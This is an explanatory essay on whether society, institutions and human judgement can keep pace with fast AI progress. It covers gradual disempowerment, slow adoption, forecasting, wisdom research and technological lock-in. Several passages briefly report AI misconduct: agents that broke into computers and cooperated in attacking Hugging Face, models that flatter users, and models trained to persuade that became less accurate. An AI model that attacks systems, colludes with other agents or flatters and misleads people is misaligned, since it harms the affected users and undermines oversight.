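This could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that alignment would not be enough to prevent it. People might become much richer while losing their say over what happens. In the worst case, AI businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to buy food even as the economy boomed.

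Kulveit and colleagues point out that if governments taxed AI businesses to give everyone an income, people would depend on the government for their living while the government no longer depended on them. They compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments are often less responsive to their citizens because they don't need to tax them.

Norway shows that oil money doesn't always have this effect. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Pensioners are another counterexample. They no longer work or fight, yet politicians compete for their votes, so the vote gives people some influence by itself. But both cases depend on courts and police forces staffed by people who would object if a government ignored an election, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace many of these people too.

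*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stalled before AI could supervise other workers or handle unusual cases, employers would still need people, who would keep some bargaining power.

There was little sign of this kind of disempowerment in the jobs that seemed most exposed. The journalist Derek Thompson reports that employment and pay were still rising for radiologists, whom many people expected AI to replace. He also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says AI still can't do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish without supervision. This counts against the view that mass replacement has begun, but it tells us little about how the process would end. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise while AI makes the remaining human workers more productive,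 then collapse before automation is complete.

### The case that society will have time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to change society over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal" although both transformed the world. *Lab vs. Life* divides the process they describe into four steps:

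1. Researchers invent a method, such as a new way to train AI.
2. Companies turn it into useful products.
3. People and businesses start using these products.
4. Organisations change their procedures, and governments change their laws, to make good use of them.

The last two steps are slow. Factories took about forty years to benefit much from electricity, because owners first had to rebuild them around the new motors. Safety concerns slow adoption further. One American tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in development but missed two-thirds of cases in a hospital study. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to test a new AI for a long time before they trust it.

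Later steps also feed back into earlier ones, because developers learn what to fix by watching people use their products. *Lab vs. Life* gives the example of Waymo's self-driving cars, which still weren't available in most places after about twenty years of development. If most useful progress works like this, a company can't get far ahead of the world by doing research in private. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect self-improving AI to be an exception.

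People can be slow to use better AI even when it is already available to them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in August 2025 that before the release of GPT-5, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users and 7 per cent of its ordinary subscribers used its reasoning models on a given day. These models work through a problem step by step and were much better at difficult questions. After ChatGPT began switching to reasoning automatically, the figures quickly rose to 7 and 24 per cent. Part of the delay was therefore due to users having to choose the models from an awkward menu, which a company can change in a day.

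In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. Their claim is about how AI affects the world, which doesn't follow directly from how good the latest model is. By the same reasoning, the much stronger models of 2026 don't refute it. Rapid change in hospitals, ministries and ordinary businesses would be better evidence against it.

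By 2026, AI companies had handed much of their own programming to AI. Axios notes that elsewhere, businesses still had to redesign their work, governments had to develop expertise, and workers had to learn when to trust AI. Even if an intelligence explosion happened quickly inside the laboratories, it could therefore take much longer to change daily life.

Slow adoption of AI helps protect society against sudden unemployment and gradual disempowerment, because both require millions of organisations to change. It helps much less against a virus or a computer attack, which may need only one group willing to use AI. It can make such attacks worse, since a criminal can adopt a new tool overnight while a hospital waits for approval. It also does little to prevent the loss of oversight in AI research, where adoption has been fastest.

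### Can people correct AI as it improves?

In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) accepts that superintelligence may come, but thinks one that is hostile to people is very improbable. He argues that Bostrom confuses the claim that people could do little to stop a superintelligence that wanted to kill them with the claim that AI research is likely to produce such a superintelligence. Agar finds the first claim plausible, but says only the second would justify a delay, and that Bostrom's thought experiments don't support it.

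Agar compares controlling AI to building a longer-lasting car battery. In 2016 nobody could build the battery that drivers wanted, but engineers knew roughly where to look and had good reason to expect success. He thinks progress in AI will solve the control problem in a similar way. He expects the first independent machines to act clumsily, so people will notice bad behaviour and correct it before the machines become dangerous. On this view, a delay would postpone the solution as well as the danger, along with benefits such as better cancer treatment.

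The events of 2026 give this view mixed support. People discovered the agents' misbehaviour and had a chance to correct it, as Agar predicted. But the agents were already skilled at breaking into computers, even though they were poor at open-ended research and far from superintelligent. Agar also expected AI systems to restrain one another, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face helped each other.

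An intelligence explosion is the hardest case for Agar's argument, because it would shorten the time between noticing a fault and facing the next, more capable system. Engineers who need six months to understand a fault can correct it before building the next generation if generations arrive yearly, but they will be six generations behind if generations arrive monthly. Agar's comparison of the risk with the benefits is also hard to judge, because he gives no probability for a hostile superintelligence, and "very improbable" could mean one in a million or one in a hundred. He likens the risk to that of a heart attack during a morning jog, but a jogger risks only his own life.

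### Could AI make institutions faster?

AI could speed up society's response as well as the danger. Chan and colleagues give safety research and government work as examples, and cite an experiment in which AI helped people with opposing views find common ground. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to forecast the effects of laws and check claims in public debate. They describe a study in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent for at least two months.

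How much this helps depends on the steps that still need people. Suppose that, for the two-year rule, research and drafting take six months, and consultation, negotiation and votes take eighteen. If AI did the research and drafting instantly, the rule would still arrive after fifteen years' worth of progress at the tenfold pace. For it to arrive after only two years' worth, a parliament would have to finish the remaining steps in about ten weeks. Some parliaments have passed emergency laws faster than that, but usually with little scrutiny, and treaties between rival countries generally take much longer.

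Governments also have to be able to use the AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that security and purchasing rules made it hard for British and American officials who worked on sensitive matters to use the best publicly available models. Changing those rules takes time too, so they recommend starting before progress speeds up.

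## Does more intelligence bring better judgement?

A parliament that uses AI to decide in weeks instead of years still has to decide well. If intelligence improves judgement, a society that becomes smarter, or hands more of its thinking to AI, should also get better at handling its inventions. Psychologists and economists have tested parts of this idea in people. Intelligence seems to help people cooperate and interpret evidence, but it is much less closely related to wisdom.

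### Cooperation

Controlling a dangerous technology often depends on people keeping an agreement that each of them could gain by breaking. Economists study this problem with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) used the game to test whether more intelligent groups cooperate better. Students at a British university solved pattern puzzles and came back two days later to play. In the main version, the researchers put high scorers in some sessions and low scorers in others, without telling them why. Across all versions, 792 people took part.

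In each round, two players chose whether to cooperate or defect. They got 48 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. A player who defected against a cooperator got 50 and left the other with 12. After each round there was a three in four chance of another, so on average three more rounds followed. A player who betrayed a cooperative partner gained 2 points immediately but, if the partner then stopped cooperating, lost 23 points in every later round, or 69 on average.

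Both groups cooperated about equally at first. Over the 45-minute session, cooperation rose to between 80 and 90 per cent among the high scorers but stayed at about 40 per cent among the low scorers. According to a questionnaire afterwards, the low scorers were no less inclined to cooperate, but they more often defected just after a round in which both players had cooperated, taking the 2 points even though they would lose more later. Their partners retaliated, and the effects of these small lapses accumulated. In games where nobody could gain by breaking a working arrangement, the two groups did about equally well.

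Proto and colleagues also ran sessions that mixed high and low scorers. Cooperation in these sessions was not significantly lower than among high scorers alone, and the low scorers' earnings gradually caught up. The high scorers apparently taught the others to cooperate by consistently punishing defection, and did not exploit them. This supports Benson-Tilsen's hope that a smarter majority would be better at restraining a reckless minority.

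The advantage mostly disappeared when the chance of another round fell to one in two, and cooperation was low in both groups except in one unusual session. Intelligence seems to help when people expect to keep dealing with each other and can learn from what happens. Trade and arms control often meet these conditions, but a race to build superintelligence may not, because the winner might never need the losers' cooperation again.

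Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that players cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma when they had information about each other's intelligence, because the more intelligent players were less trusting of less able partners (*Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*). If people knew who had been enhanced as embryos, some of the cooperation gained from higher intelligence could be lost.

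### Reading unwelcome evidence

To judge well, people also have to accept evidence that goes against their side. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults the results of an invented experiment. In one version, 223 patients who used a new skin cream got better and 75 got worse. Among patients who did not use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75 per cent of the cream's users improved, compared with 84 per cent of the others, but the cream looks successful because 223 is by far the largest of the four numbers.

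Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with cities in place of patients and crime in place of rashes. The researchers varied which conclusion the numbers supported. They also tested participants' numeracy, meaning their skill with numbers and their readiness to use it. Numeracy is related to intelligence but narrower.

About three-quarters of the most numerate tenth got the skin cream problem right, but only 57 per cent got the gun problem right. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics, compared with 25 points for less numerate people. Kahan and colleagues attribute this to people's incentives. One citizen's opinion on gun control has almost no effect on the law, but an opinion their group rejects can lose them friends. People who are good at reasoning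 may therefore use that skill to defend their group's position. If so, a smarter public might become more divided over AI or embryo selection once political parties took sides.

Most attempts to repeat this result have failed. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) counts one independent success, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. One of the failures, reported in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues), suggests that the difficulty in repeating the result is not specific to the United States.

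Members of the original team replied that small or untypical samples might explain the failures. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore tested 2,355 people from a panel that one of the original researchers accepted as representative of Americans. The test covered five topics, including gun control, immigration and taxes. Participants were about 9 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. That gap was about the same at every level of numeracy, and more numerate people were more accurate whether or not they liked the answer.

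This is better evidence than the original study, because the sample was twice as large and the researchers had published their plan in advance. It suggests that smarter voters would make fewer mistakes about evidence but still lean towards their own side.

Making the evidence easier to read may reduce this bias more easily than making the readers smarter. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) gave people a similar problem about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms increased support for extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the political bias only slightly, but adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially. A statistics office could start adding percentages immediately, whereas raising intelligence through embryo selection would take a generation.

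### Is wisdom related to IQ?

Psychologists who study wisdom disagree about what it is, but a group of them agreed on a common model after meeting in 2019. According to *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2023), a wise person in this model considers several points of view, admits the limits of their knowledge, adapts to the situation, and balances their own interests with those of others. Wisdom in this sense is close to good judgement about ends and risks, though it puts more weight on getting along with people.

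In some tests, people report how wisely they behave. In others, they work through a problem, such as what to consider if a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away. The psychologist Igor Grossmann gives people descriptions of conflicts and asks how they think events will unfold. Trained raters score the answers for things like recognising uncertainty and looking for a compromise.

*How to measure wisdom* compared four wisdom tests with a test of inductive reasoning that used puzzles like those in IQ tests. The correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even at 0.22, reasoning scores account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in wisdom scores. The correlations with vocabulary were also low, between 0.12 and 0.18.

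Suppose the correlation reflects a real effect of intelligence on wisdom. A treatment that raised everyone's IQ by 30 points, or two standard deviations, would then raise wisdom by twice the correlation, also measured in standard deviations. The table shows where a person of average wisdom would then rank compared with people today.

| Correlation between intelligence and wisdom | Rise in wisdom, in standard deviations | New rank by today's standards |
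|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50th percentile |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 58th percentile |
| 0.22 | 0.44 | 67th percentile |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 84th percentile |

The same person would be at the 98th percentile for intelligence. This calculation is rough because unreliable tests make a correlation look weaker than it is, and people who are good at tests may score well on both kinds of test without being any wiser.

Intelligence may also matter more for some kinds of wisdom than for others. According to a summary published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, intelligent people don't report behaving more wisely in daily life, but they do tend to give wiser advice on especially difficult dilemmas. Nobody knows whether they would follow that advice themselves. Wisdom may need only average intelligence, according to the summary, and knowledge gained from experience matters more to it than skill at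 unfamiliar puzzles. Steering a new technology involves very hard dilemmas, so intelligence could help more there than in ordinary life.

Grossmann's own work suggests that wise reasoning is useful in ways that intelligence is not. *A route to well-being*, which he wrote with colleagues, found that Americans who reasoned more wisely about social conflicts were more satisfied with life, had better relationships and lived longer. The link between wise reasoning and well-being remained after allowing for verbal ability, while intelligence had no link with well-being. But these findings concern how well people's own lives go, and a person who is good at settling family arguments can still misjudge the risks of a virus laboratory.

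### Would smarter people have fewer problems?

The philosopher Phil Torres, who has also written as Philippe Verdoux, thinks history counts against the hope that greater intelligence would make humanity safer. Torres (2010), in *If Only We Were Smarter!*, argues as follows:

1. As our ancestors' brains grew, they made better tools, from sharpened stones to tools with several parts.
2. Better tools let people do more damage. Many large animals died out as humans spread, partly because of hunting, and species now disappear about 100 times faster than they used to.
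3. IQ scores rose during the twentieth century, and people are now more able to cause a global catastrophe than ever before.
4. Intelligence and destructive power have therefore grown together, so we have little reason to expect that more intelligence would solve our problems.

Torres's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence automatically helps a species survive. But it doesn't show that a smarter society would handle the same technology worse. People did most of the damage in the last 10,000 years, when brains changed little, so growth in knowledge and population explains the damage better than growth in intelligence. Torres also leaves out successes, such as the eradication of smallpox. He cites estimates that humanity has a 25 to 50 per cent chance of destroying itself within a century, but these are guesses and aren't evidence of a trend.

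A more recent version of the doubt concerns strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them in time. If IQs worldwide had an average of 100 and the usual spread, about 11 million people would score above 145. Almost none of them work on reducing the danger from AI. Critics of human enhancement conclude that strategic competence has surprisingly little to do with IQ, so smarter people might create new strategic problems without getting better at solving them.

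The figure of 11 million is probably too high, because IQ scales come mainly from rich countries. With a world average of 90, it would be about a million, which is still a lot of people. The argument's bigger weakness is that something can be rare among intelligent people and still much more common among them than among everyone else. Suppose 2,000 people worked on the dangers of AI and half of them had IQs above 145. Using the figure of 11 million, that would be one in 11,000 high scorers, compared with about one in 8 million other people. Part of the difference would come from employers choosing clever applicants. Many intelligent people have also considered the danger and concluded that it is small, which may be a mistake but isn't necessarily a failure of strategy.

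Benson-Tilsen replies that strategic competence is like other rare abilities, such as solving deep philosophical problems, understanding very different people and organising large groups. He thinks each of these requires both high intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified. A person who has those traits can achieve a lot more with a higher IQ. Intelligence can also make up for missing traits, but only inefficiently and with the right ideas.

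In a country of 60 million people where one person in 1,000 has these traits, regardless of IQ, about 81,000 people would have IQs above 145, and 81 of them would also have the traits. A 10-point rise in the average IQ would make both groups about seven times as large. There would be 588 brilliant strategists instead of 81, but also about half a million more brilliant people without the traits.

Whether that is good depends on how judgement spreads. If one person finds a safer way to build AI and everyone can copy it, the number of strategists matters most. If safety depends on every laboratory showing restraint, the proportion of people with good judgement matters instead, and this would be no higher than before. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges the second possibility in his list of objections to enhancement, where he compares it to giving a three-year-old the strength of an adult but not the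 self-control. He also thinks it would be very valuable to learn how to influence the other traits, for example through better parenting.

### What AI does for judgement

AI has improved quickly at forecasting, the part of judgement that is easiest to score. Researchers usually use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

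The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares the predictions of AI models with those of the public and of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In October 2025, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model, GPT-4.5, where lower scores are better. A year earlier, the public had been slightly ahead of every AI model, but by October 2025 many models had overtaken the public. The institute projected that AI would catch up with superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Companies have since released much stronger models, so the gap may already have closed.

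In the summer of 2025, an AI system from the British company Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in a tournament run by the forecasting website Metaculus. Governments could use such systems to estimate, for example, how likely a new rule is to reduce accidents. But forecasters in these contests answer questions chosen by someone else, and the answers become known fairly soon. Deciding which question to ask and how much risk is acceptable is a different skill.

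AI can also change what people believe. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This skill can improve judgement, as when conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories, but it can equally help someone spread a false belief.

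An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Models became more persuasive when developers trained them for it or told them to pack their arguments with information, but the same methods generally made their claims less accurate. A campaign that measures only how many minds it changes would therefore tend to choose a less truthful AI.

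Some researchers want to build wisdom into AI. In *Imagining and Building Wise Machines* (2024), Johnson, Karimi, Grossmann and colleagues argue that AI is weakest at problems with unclear goals or unpredictable consequences. They divide wisdom into two levels: strategies for dealing with a problem, such as following a rule of thumb, and metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Metacognition helps a person choose a strategy, decide when to ask for another opinion, and judge whether they know enough to act.

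Suppose an AI is advising a town on flood defences, and a model of the river predicts that a certain wall would be high enough. An AI with good metacognition would notice that the model relied on records from a drier period. It would also ask residents which losses they most wanted to avoid before recommending anything. Johnson and colleagues expect such an AI to cope better with new situations, explain itself more clearly and cooperate more easily. These benefits are plausible, but their paper is mainly a proposal, and an AI that knew its own limits could still serve a bad purpose.

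### Why measurable abilities grow faster

An embryo company can raise expected IQ because it can select embryos by a score, and an AI company can make a model better at programming because a computer can check whether the code works. Both keep what improves the measured result, so judgement improves only as far as it correlates with what they measure.

Wisdom is a harder target than intelligence because different tests of it can give different results. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* starts from the problem that models of wisdom correlate poorly, so a person could score high on one test and average on another. Important decisions also take a long time to judge. A forecaster can learn within months whether a prediction about an election was right, but a government that relaxes its rules on virus research may not learn for thirty years whether that was wise. Research and schooling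 have focused on intelligence, the easier target. Grossmann and Brienza (2018), in *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership*, argue that education and public policy have largely neglected wisdom compared with intelligence.

A poor test of wisdom could make things worse. If developers rewarded an AI whenever raters thought an answer sounded humble, it might learn to add "others may see this differently" to every answer without getting better at recognising its mistakes. Developers would need tests that are harder to game, such as checking whether an AI asks for help on the problems it would otherwise get wrong. Nobody has a comparable test of whether an AI chooses worthwhile goals, partly because people disagree about which goals are worthwhile.

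Judgement could still keep pace with intelligence overall, even if it didn't in every person or machine. A few wise advisers, human or artificial, might be enough if decision-makers listened to them and early mistakes left time to learn. The cooperation experiments are encouraging because players who made mistakes got many more chances and could learn from better players.

Listening to good advice may be harder than getting it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers higher than those of an AI that didn't flatter them, which gives companies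 a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

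## How could a society tell whether it is heading in a good direction?

Flattery can mislead a whole society as well as one person, if only those who benefit from its way of life get to judge it. To know whether their society was improving, its members would need at least six things:

- a standard of "good" that they can question and revise, because most earlier societies were confident of standards that now look terrible
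- truthful information about everyone their society affects, including those who have no voice
- some link between what they can measure now and what happens in the long run, which the philosophers James Lenman and Hilary Greaves find hard to establish
- warning before a change becomes irreversible, which the technology scholar David Collingridge thought usually comes too late
- judges whose values did not come from the process they are judging, which is hard to arrange if cultures drift in the way the economist Robin Hanson describes
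- enough agreement to act on what they learn

### A slave-holding society that scores well

Imagine a society of 700 free people and 300 slaves. Every ten years its government asks the free people how satisfied they are with life, on a scale from 0 to 10, and publishes the average. Nobody asks the slaves, but the table shows what they would have said.

| | At the start | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
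| Free people | 700, average 7 | 700, average 7.5 |
| Slaves | 300, average 2 | 450, average 1.5 |
| Published score | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Score for everyone | 5.5 | 5.2 |

Economic output would probably rise too, because the owners would have more people working for them. The government could report steady progress using only accurate figures.

The American South before the Civil War resembled this society. In 1860 about 4 million people, a third of the population of the slave states, were slaves. Several states made it a crime to teach them to read, and Southern courts did not let them testify against white people. From 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives set aside petitions against slavery without discussing them.

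False information also helped people defend slavery. The 1840 census wrongly reported that insanity was about ten times as common among black people in the free states as in the slave states. The physician Edward Jarvis checked the returns and found that they listed insane black residents in towns with no black residents at all. John C. Calhoun, then Secretary of State, still used the figures to argue that freedom was bad for black people. In 1851 another doctor, Samuel Cartwright, described the tendency of slaves to run away as a mental illness.

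A correct census would not have been enough to change minds, because someone who thought the suffering of slaves didn't matter could have read an accurate figure for it and carried on as before. The runaways had lived under both systems and hardly any chose to go back, which made them much better evidence than the census.

Oppressed groups have won many of their rights by protesting, striking and persuading others. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, points out that this can't work for everyone. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't organise. If engineers ever create digital minds with feelings, they could design them never to complain. A society that waits for complaints could therefore miss harm to either group.

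### Wrongs that nobody has noticed

Abolitionists told the South that slavery was wrong, but a society might also be doing something terrible that hardly anyone has thought to question. Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that this is probably true of every society, including the United States today. He defines a moral catastrophe as a wrong about as serious as killing or enslaving people, on the scale of a million victims a year, for which much of the population shares responsibility.

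The first of Williams's two arguments is historical. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. Nearly every other society has had equally serious blind spots, and its members usually thought well of themselves. Williams thinks the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right. His own parents grew up when many Americans took racial segregation for granted.

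This argument seems to rely on modern values to condemn the past while assuming they may be wrong today. But two societies that disagree about slavery can't both be right, so there has been a great deal of moral error whichever values are correct. It is harder to say whether most of these errors were catastrophic without relying on some of our own values.

The other argument is about the number of possible mistakes. A society could be wrong about who counts morally, what harms them, how severely to punish, how much it owes to the poor abroad or to future generations, and much else. Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure, on each of 15 such questions, that society isn't doing something catastrophic. If the questions are independent, the chance that society is right on all of them is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46 per cent. The result depends a good deal on the assumptions:

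| Chance of each mistake | How the 15 possible mistakes are related | Chance that society is making none of them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Independent | 46% |
| 5% | No two can be true together | 25% |
| 5% | All true or all false together | 95% |
| 1% | Independent | 86% |

Williams considers 46 per cent generous, because some mistakes rule each other out. For example, a country can't punish criminals both too harshly and too leniently. But mistakes can also have a common cause. A society that is wrong about whether animals matter is likely to be wrong about farming, fishing and laboratory experiments. We therefore can't use the calculation to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but it shows that being fairly sure about each question is not enough.

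Both arguments assume that a society can be wrong about morality, even by accident, which some philosophers deny. Those philosophers could still ask whether people would be horrified by their own practices if they knew more.

A society cannot easily guard against a wrong that nobody has identified. A person who is unsure whether eating animals is wrong can stop eating meat, but a country that is unsure about foreign wars has no equally safe choice, because it may do wrong by fighting too many or too few. Williams therefore recommends two general precautions. The first is to speed up intellectual progress, above all in ethics, so that people find the mistake sooner. The second is to stay flexible, including by keeping savings to pay for a sudden change of policy and making laws easy to amend.

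He thinks these aims could justify sacrifices as large as those made in a war, such as living more frugally or giving up some privacy, though he admits that such measures might themselves be wrong. Discoveries also have to reach the people who can use them. For example, a philosopher may know that conscious beings deserve protection, a scientist may know that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer may be able to design a safer net, but dolphins will keep dying in nets until someone tells the fishermen.

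More intelligence would probably speed up the search for mistakes, but it would also speed up the invention of weapons. Williams warns against technical knowledge without moral wisdom, using the example of Genghis Khan with nuclear missiles.

### Can people judge the culture that formed them?

Most people in rich democracies think that attitudes to slavery, women and religious minorities have improved over the last three centuries. They may well be right, but as Forethought notes, they learned their standards from the same history they are judging. People would probably see history as progress whatever values it had produced.

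Liberal values may have spread for reasons unrelated to whether they are correct. They may suit industrial economies, or their spread may be due to the power of Britain and then America. Outside pressure can also change sincere beliefs. In 1890, after years of pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation that Mormons should stop practising polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

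Hanson describes a more alarming process, which he calls cultural drift. For most of history there were thousands of small cultures, and their norms changed partly at random. Cultures with harmful norms lost people to famine, war or more successful neighbours, so the damage stayed local and the norms died out. Today there are a few very large cultures, which copy each other's elites, and wealth and peace protect them from the consequences of bad norms. Activists and fashions also change norms faster than before. Hanson thinks cultures now make more mistakes and have lost most of what used to correct those mistakes.

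Hanson's main evidence is the fall in birth rates. South Korea had 0.72 births per woman in 2023, while a population needs about 2.1 to stay the same size without immigration. If that rate lasted, each generation would be about a third the size of the one before. He expects small, insular and fertile groups such as the Amish to eventually replace the dominant culture.

Hanson's theory explains why a whole civilisation could approve of its own decline. But he counts a norm as successful if it helps a culture survive and grow, and by that measure the norms of slave-holding empires succeeded for centuries. Moorhouse and MacAskill fear almost the opposite, that competition between groups will determine the future whatever people want. Someone who accepts both worries would want many different cultures to compare, and some way to stop the most ruthless from winning.

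AI is not a fully outside judge of a society's direction, because it learned mostly from text written by the people it would be judging. Another problem, described by the philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold, is that people want machines to behave better than people do, but are confused about their ideals and disagree about them. Price and Vold think superintelligent machines might find ways to a better world if people could tell them clearly enough what to look for. They also worry that such machines would restrict people so skilfully that nobody would notice.

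There are partial substitutes for an outside judge. Emigrants can compare two societies from experience, and critics in one country can say what nobody dares to say in another. Before a change, a society could also record what its members hope for and fear, so that their later approval isn't the only evidence.

### Which effects last?

Even with a perfect description of the present, we might be able to predict little about the distant future. In an extreme example Lenman gave in 2000, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman, and some two thousand years later one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. Nobody could have foreseen this, and almost any action might have consequences as large. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness.

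Greaves distinguished two versions of the problem of unforeseeable effects in 2016. In the simple version, we have no more reason to expect a distant disaster from sparing someone's life than from killing them. The unknown effects cancel out as far as anyone can tell, so it makes sense to judge by the effects we can foresee. In the complex version, there are reasons on each side and no good way to weigh them. For example, faster AI might bring cures sooner, but it might also leave less time to prepare for dangerous systems. Not knowing which effect is larger doesn't justify assuming that they cancel out.

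Many effects also fade. If a reform's effect shrinks by 1 per cent a year, less than 1 per cent of it remains after 500 years. Such fading would make it hard to either improve or ruin the distant future.

Lock-in is the exception. It is a state of affairs, good or bad, that later generations can no longer change. If people could tell that an event would cause lock-in, they would know at least one thing about its long-run effects, namely that they would not fade. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists several ways this could happen within our lifetimes:

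- AI enforces a law or constitution indefinitely.
- A small group gains power over the whole world.
- People or machines settle other star systems, and the first to arrive keep them.
- Some people, or digital minds, become immortal and stay in charge.
- Engineers design new kinds of beings, or people permanently alter their own motives.

In the past, tyrants died and their successors could change course. An immortal ruler or an AI enforcer might prevent that. MacAskill, who lists these possibilities, says he isn't very confident that they will happen. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. This figure is his personal judgement and would be difficult to test.

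### Too early to know, too late to change

People can prevent lock-in only if they foresee it. In 1980 Collingridge described why they often don't, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, businesses and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, Los Angeles already depended on cars when the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced the city's smog to car exhaust in the early 1950s.

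Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, notes that people also describe this as a problem of pacing. A simple model shows why pace matters. Suppose a product's harm becomes visible when 1 per cent of households use it, and removing it becomes impractical at 32 per cent. Use doubles five times between those points. Suppose also that researchers need one year to prove the cause and a parliament needs two years to act.

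| Time for use to double | Interval between visible harm and entrenchment | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10 years | 7 years |
| 1 year | 5 years | 2 years |
| 6 months | 2.5 years | 6 months too late |
| 3 months | 15 months | 21 months too late |

With these numbers, the law arrives too late if use doubles in less than about seven months. If AI halved the time needed for research and legislation, that limit would fall to between three and four months. But AI can't speed up evidence that takes years to appear, such as a chemical's effect on children as they grow up.

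Embryo selection could become common before its harms appear, even though it spreads slowly. Suppose parents use it for 1 per cent of births, the share doubles every five years, and some of the variants they select cause a mental illness that begins at 25. By the time the first cases appeared, parents would be using it for 32 per cent of births. They could stop immediately, but that would not help the people already born with those variants.

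The dilemma isn't hopeless. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the law professor Edward Parson finds that governments have done fairly well when a new technology causes a familiar kind of harm, as when a new factory process emits a pollutant whose effects chemists already know. They have also done well when operators build in many layers of safety, as in aviation, and when the danger comes from research that public funders can pause.

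Governments have struggled more when the harm came about in a way nobody knew of, when it depends on how people respond, or when the technology is too vaguely defined to describe in law. AI and the genetic enhancement of children's intelligence are both among these harder cases. Parson puts AI in the last group, and he mentions enhancement as a case that depends on people's responses, because parents might feel forced to compete.

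He suggests acting earlier on weaker evidence and loosening or tightening the rules as people learn more. That would prevent some harms, but it would also stop some safe, useful inventions and give unelected experts more power.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, question Collingridge's picture of society as standing outside research and controlling the product later. They think much modern research has a practical purpose from the start, so people can debate that purpose before anyone knows the effects. This helps with AI, because several companies openly say they want to build superintelligence. It helps less with side effects. The chemists who developed CFCs wanted a refrigerant that wouldn't burn or poison people, and they succeeded, but CFCs damaged the ozone layer.

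### How much agreement is enough?

A society may know that something is wrong and still do nothing because its members disagree about the remedy. The United States abolished slavery only after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people.

People today widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Forethought argues that this agreement may not last, because these things are useful to people with almost any goal. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values people getting what they want would both build a hospital. But if technology could redesign minds, the first might favour beings in permanent bliss with few desires, which the second would consider a waste. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start together and walk ten metres in any direction are still close, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart.

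Superintelligent advisers could correct the factual mistakes that cause many political disagreements. But the advisers might not lead people to the same values, and people could ignore advice they disliked. Greater wealth may not make everyone generous. Billionaires give away about 6 per cent of what their fortunes could earn in a year, by the essay's estimate.

Trade could partly make up for a lack of agreement about which future is best. If one group wanted a pleasant life for people in our galaxy and another wanted as many happy beings as possible, the first could have the Milky Way and the second could have the rest of the reachable universe. Each would get nearly everything it wanted. This wouldn't work if one group thought the other's plans were evil, or if the stronger group could take everything.

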